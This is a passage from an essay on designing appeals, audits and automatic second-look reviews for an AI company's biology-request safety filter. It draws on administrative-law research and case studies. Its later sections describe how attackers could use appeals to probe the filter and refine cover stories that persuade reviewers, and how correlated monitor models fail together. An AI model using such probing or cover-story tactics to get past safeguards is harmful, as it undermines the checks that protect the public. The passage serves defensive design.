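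Appeals reach the same 3.5% of errors in every row, but reviewing them costs least when the filter is already good and most when users most need help. No company would hire the 3,600 reviewers that the last row requires. It would fix the filter instead, as Anthropic did without needing appeals when it rewrote its biology rules in August 2026.

### Correcting the system instead of the case

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who studied welfare and disability claims in the 1970s, argued that agencies should correct errors in roughly this way. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) recounts his case against relying on hearings and appeals, which work for a claimant who is "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful" at presenting facts. Few claimants were. A 1965 study of several hundred people who had been refused welfare found only two who knew enough about the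 hearing process to use it.

Mashaw wanted agencies to set standards for accuracy and speed, audit their decisions continually, and respond to recurring errors with training or extra staff. Finding mistakes would then be the agency's job instead of the claimant's. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) later proposed something similar for automated decisions, with quality control partly replacing the contest between two sides.

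*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) applies this reasoning to social media. Regulators tend to picture a platform as a court that decides one post at a time, so they demand more rights of appeal. Douek argues that at the scale of a large platform this produces "accountability theatre", because the choices that matter are made before any individual case arises. For an AI filter, those choices include the threshold, the training examples and the width of the safety margin.

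Appeals can fail badly at exposing a faulty automated system, as they did in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used software that accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. People could appeal through several levels, yet the system ran for nearly two years. Ho, Martin and colleagues conclude that individual appeals probably do little to make a whole system more accurate.

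Kate Klonick, another scholar of online speech, objects that Douek separates the systemic from the individual too sharply. Klonick writes in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that systems thinking "is both the ocean and the wave". An individual complaint is also evidence about the system, and sometimes better evidence than an audit.

Suppose 20 of the 50,000 errors each day involve weakened vaccine strains. A monthly audit of 1,000 random blocks would probably include none of them. If 3.5% of the affected researchers appeal, the company receives about 21 such appeals a month, enough for an alert reviewer to notice a pattern. Appeals are a good way to discover small groups whom the filter treats badly, even though they leave most errors uncorrected.

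Marcus and colleagues also want to keep individual hearings but make them easier to use. They draw on *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which a father faced jail over unpaid child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a free lawyer, but that the state had to offer some substitute, such as asking him directly whether he could pay. An appeal form could likewise ask a blocked user a direct question. A researcher would see "Is the organism in your file live, weakened or killed?" instead of an empty box marked "Explain why this was a mistake".

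### What happened when a veterans' board checked its own work

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, ran a quality programme that on paper looks much like what Mashaw wanted. For nearly 15 years, it picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time lawyers. When the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

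*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compares cases that went through review with cases that didn't. Across nearly 600,000 cases, review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often the courts reversed the Board. This is unusually strong evidence because cases were selected for review at random, so the two groups should have differed only in the review itself.

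The researchers think the failure probably came from the programme's design. The Board used the same programme to measure its accuracy and to correct its errors, so each error the team recorded made the Board look less accurate. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* and say the programme served to reassure Congress. Ames had run the Board's quality office. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62% more cases than in 2017. Researchers dispute the accuracy figure in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

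This weakens the case for sampling but doesn't refute Mashaw, who wanted audits to change how an agency works. The Board's lawyers corrected individual drafts, and when GAO later examined its quality checks, the Board still hadn't fully assessed what caused its common errors. An AI company can do more with the errors it finds than the Board could with a memo to one judge, which may change one decision, because retraining a classifier changes every decision it makes afterwards.

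Deciding what to count as an error is almost the same problem here, since Anthropic's definition of a false positive excludes harmless requests that it meant to block. Ames and colleagues favour a mix of outside intervention, oversight by the people affected, and internal management. For a biology filter, that would mean letting working biologists help decide what counts as an error.

### An automatic second look

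A company could also have a stronger classifier recheck every block before the user sees it. Guards already work partly this way. In an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a small model read everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a model roughly three times as expensive. The small model accounted for 77% of the total cost. A third model ten times as expensive as the second, reading only the 0.5% of requests that the filter would otherwise block, would add about 12% to the total cost.

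Assume this third model upholds 99% of the correct blocks and 10% of the mistaken ones. If its errors are independent of the filter's, the share of harmless requests blocked falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the share of dangerous requests caught falls from 95% to about 94%. Each day the second look releases about 45,000 harmless answers and about ten dangerous ones, or 4,700 harmless answers for each dangerous one. It corrects about 25 times as many errors as the appeals could, including errors that affect people who would never have appealed. The second look is a clear gain if one dangerous answer does as much harm as 1,000 needless blocks, but a loss if it does as much harm as 10,000.

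This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two models make errors independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated hacking tests, warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, it releases 22,500 harmless answers instead of 45,000. If it repeats all of them, it releases none, and the company has what the paper calls "one detector with extra latency". Combining different kinds of detector should help. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that needs little compute, followed by a separate language model that works from written instructions.

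Even an independent second look can use only what is in the conversation. It could detect that the researcher's strain is weakened if her file says so, but not that her university's safety committee had approved the project. It also won't release requests in the safety margin unless the company gives it a narrower rule than the first filter's. The second look can replace most appeals about misread text, leaving human reviewers to handle the cases that depend on outside facts.

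### Audits and group complaints

A second look also gives the company a running estimate of its errors, because every disagreement between the two models is a possible mistake. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) makes this point about public agencies, which could use AI to check all their decisions instead of a small sample. People still have to check the second model. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) suggests a "human alongside the loop", in which staff regularly check a random sample of an AI system's outputs for errors.

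Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 blocks at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, a little over half the time that appeals in the example take every day. If 98% turn out to be errors, the company knows the true share to within about one percentage point. It should publish the figure for each subject separately, since a bad rule can go unnoticed in an average. Google's researchers also measure false positives separately for different kinds of harmless traffic, including short requests that tend to set off a filter needlessly and long documents from ordinary use.

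Random samples are nearly useless for finding the dangerous requests that a filter misses. In the example, about one in 200,000 of the requests the filter allows is dangerous (50 of almost 10 million a day), so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. An audit that counts only needless blocks would push the company to loosen the filter without showing how many more dangerous requests would get through. Auditors therefore need to test the filter with requests they already know to be harmless or dangerous, including some of each.

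The US tax agency has used this method on its telephone helpline for decades. In the 1970s, federal auditors called with prepared tax questions and found that about 87% of the answers were correct. The agency objected to the design of the auditors' later tests and started its own test calls in 1988, a system that GAO had checked and accepted by 1989. The agency reported 90.4% accuracy in 2023. Unlike the veterans' board, the tax agency had outsiders who had measured the same thing and could tell if its figures were too high.

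Auditors find only the errors they recognise as errors. A group complaint, like a petition against a federal rule, lets the people affected say that the rule itself is wrong.

Lawsuits over public benefits suggest how to design an appeals process. In the federal case over Michigan's fraud software, the court refused to let the victims sue as a class because their situations varied too much. The four remaining plaintiffs eventually lost. Michigan's state courts were more willing to treat the victims as a group and held that the agency had violated the state constitution. In Missouri, people who couldn't reach the state's food-aid office for a required interview persuaded a federal court to monitor how well the office answered calls and offered interviews. The lost interviews had a single cause, which the court could order the office to fix for everyone.

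A company should therefore accept complaints about a rule without making each complainant prove that their block was a mistake. Once enough users or a recognised scientific society had complained, the company would have to audit a sample of blocks under that rule and publish a reasoned answer. It could share the sensitive details only with an outside reviewer who has access to the secret rules.

### When attackers appeal

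Attackers can use appeals to probe the filter, and they can lie to the reviewer. Both make an appeals channel riskier than the earlier figures suggest, because attackers have more reason than honest users to appeal. A blocked student may accept a weaker answer, but someone who needs the blocked answer for an attack will appeal.

To see how much this matters, assume that reviewers release 90% of the harmless requests they see and 5% of the dangerous ones:

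| Who appeals | Harmless answers released a day | Dangerous answers released a day | Harmless for each dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% of everyone | 1,575 | 1.7 | About 950 |
| 3.5% of honest users and every attacker | 1,575 | 47.5 | 33 |
| The same, after identity checks | 790 | 4.8 | About 170 |

The last row assumes that identity checks deter half of the honest users and 90% of the attackers. This raises the ratio of honest users to attackers fivefold, but the channel still releases far more dangerous answers for each harmless one than the automatic second look does. All three versions are worth having for hacking requests where a dangerous answer is only a few times worse than a needless block, but none is worth having for biology requests where it is 1,000 times worse. A company could still hear biology appeals from anonymous users and use them to improve the filter, but it should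 release an answer only to someone whose identity and work it has checked.

Delay does little harm to honest users when a fallback model has already answered, and it slows an attacker who needs each result before choosing the next attempt. A company could send out all its appeal decisions once a day. It could also limit each account to, say, three appeals a month. An attacker who needed 1,000 decisions would then have to keep 28 accounts open for a year, each at risk of a ban. The limit would be too tight for a laboratory that triggers the filter every day, but such a laboratory should have verified access.

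An attacker whose appeal succeeds learns which cover story persuades a human reviewer. Ordinary probing doesn't reveal this, because resending a request only shows how the classifier scores the text. A cover story is much less useful if the company requires evidence it can check independently, such as confirmation from a university's safety office.

Finally, a successful appeal should release only the answer to the blocked request, and only to the account that appealed. If one successful appeal automatically changed the filter for everybody, an attacker with a convincing lie could open it to every other attacker. But this limit means the next virologist still gets blocked. To address this, the company can collect successful appeals under each rule. When several independent users have won on the same point, it can test a narrower rule against both harmless and dangerous requests before retraining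 the classifier. The researcher's appeal would then help other virologists a few weeks later.
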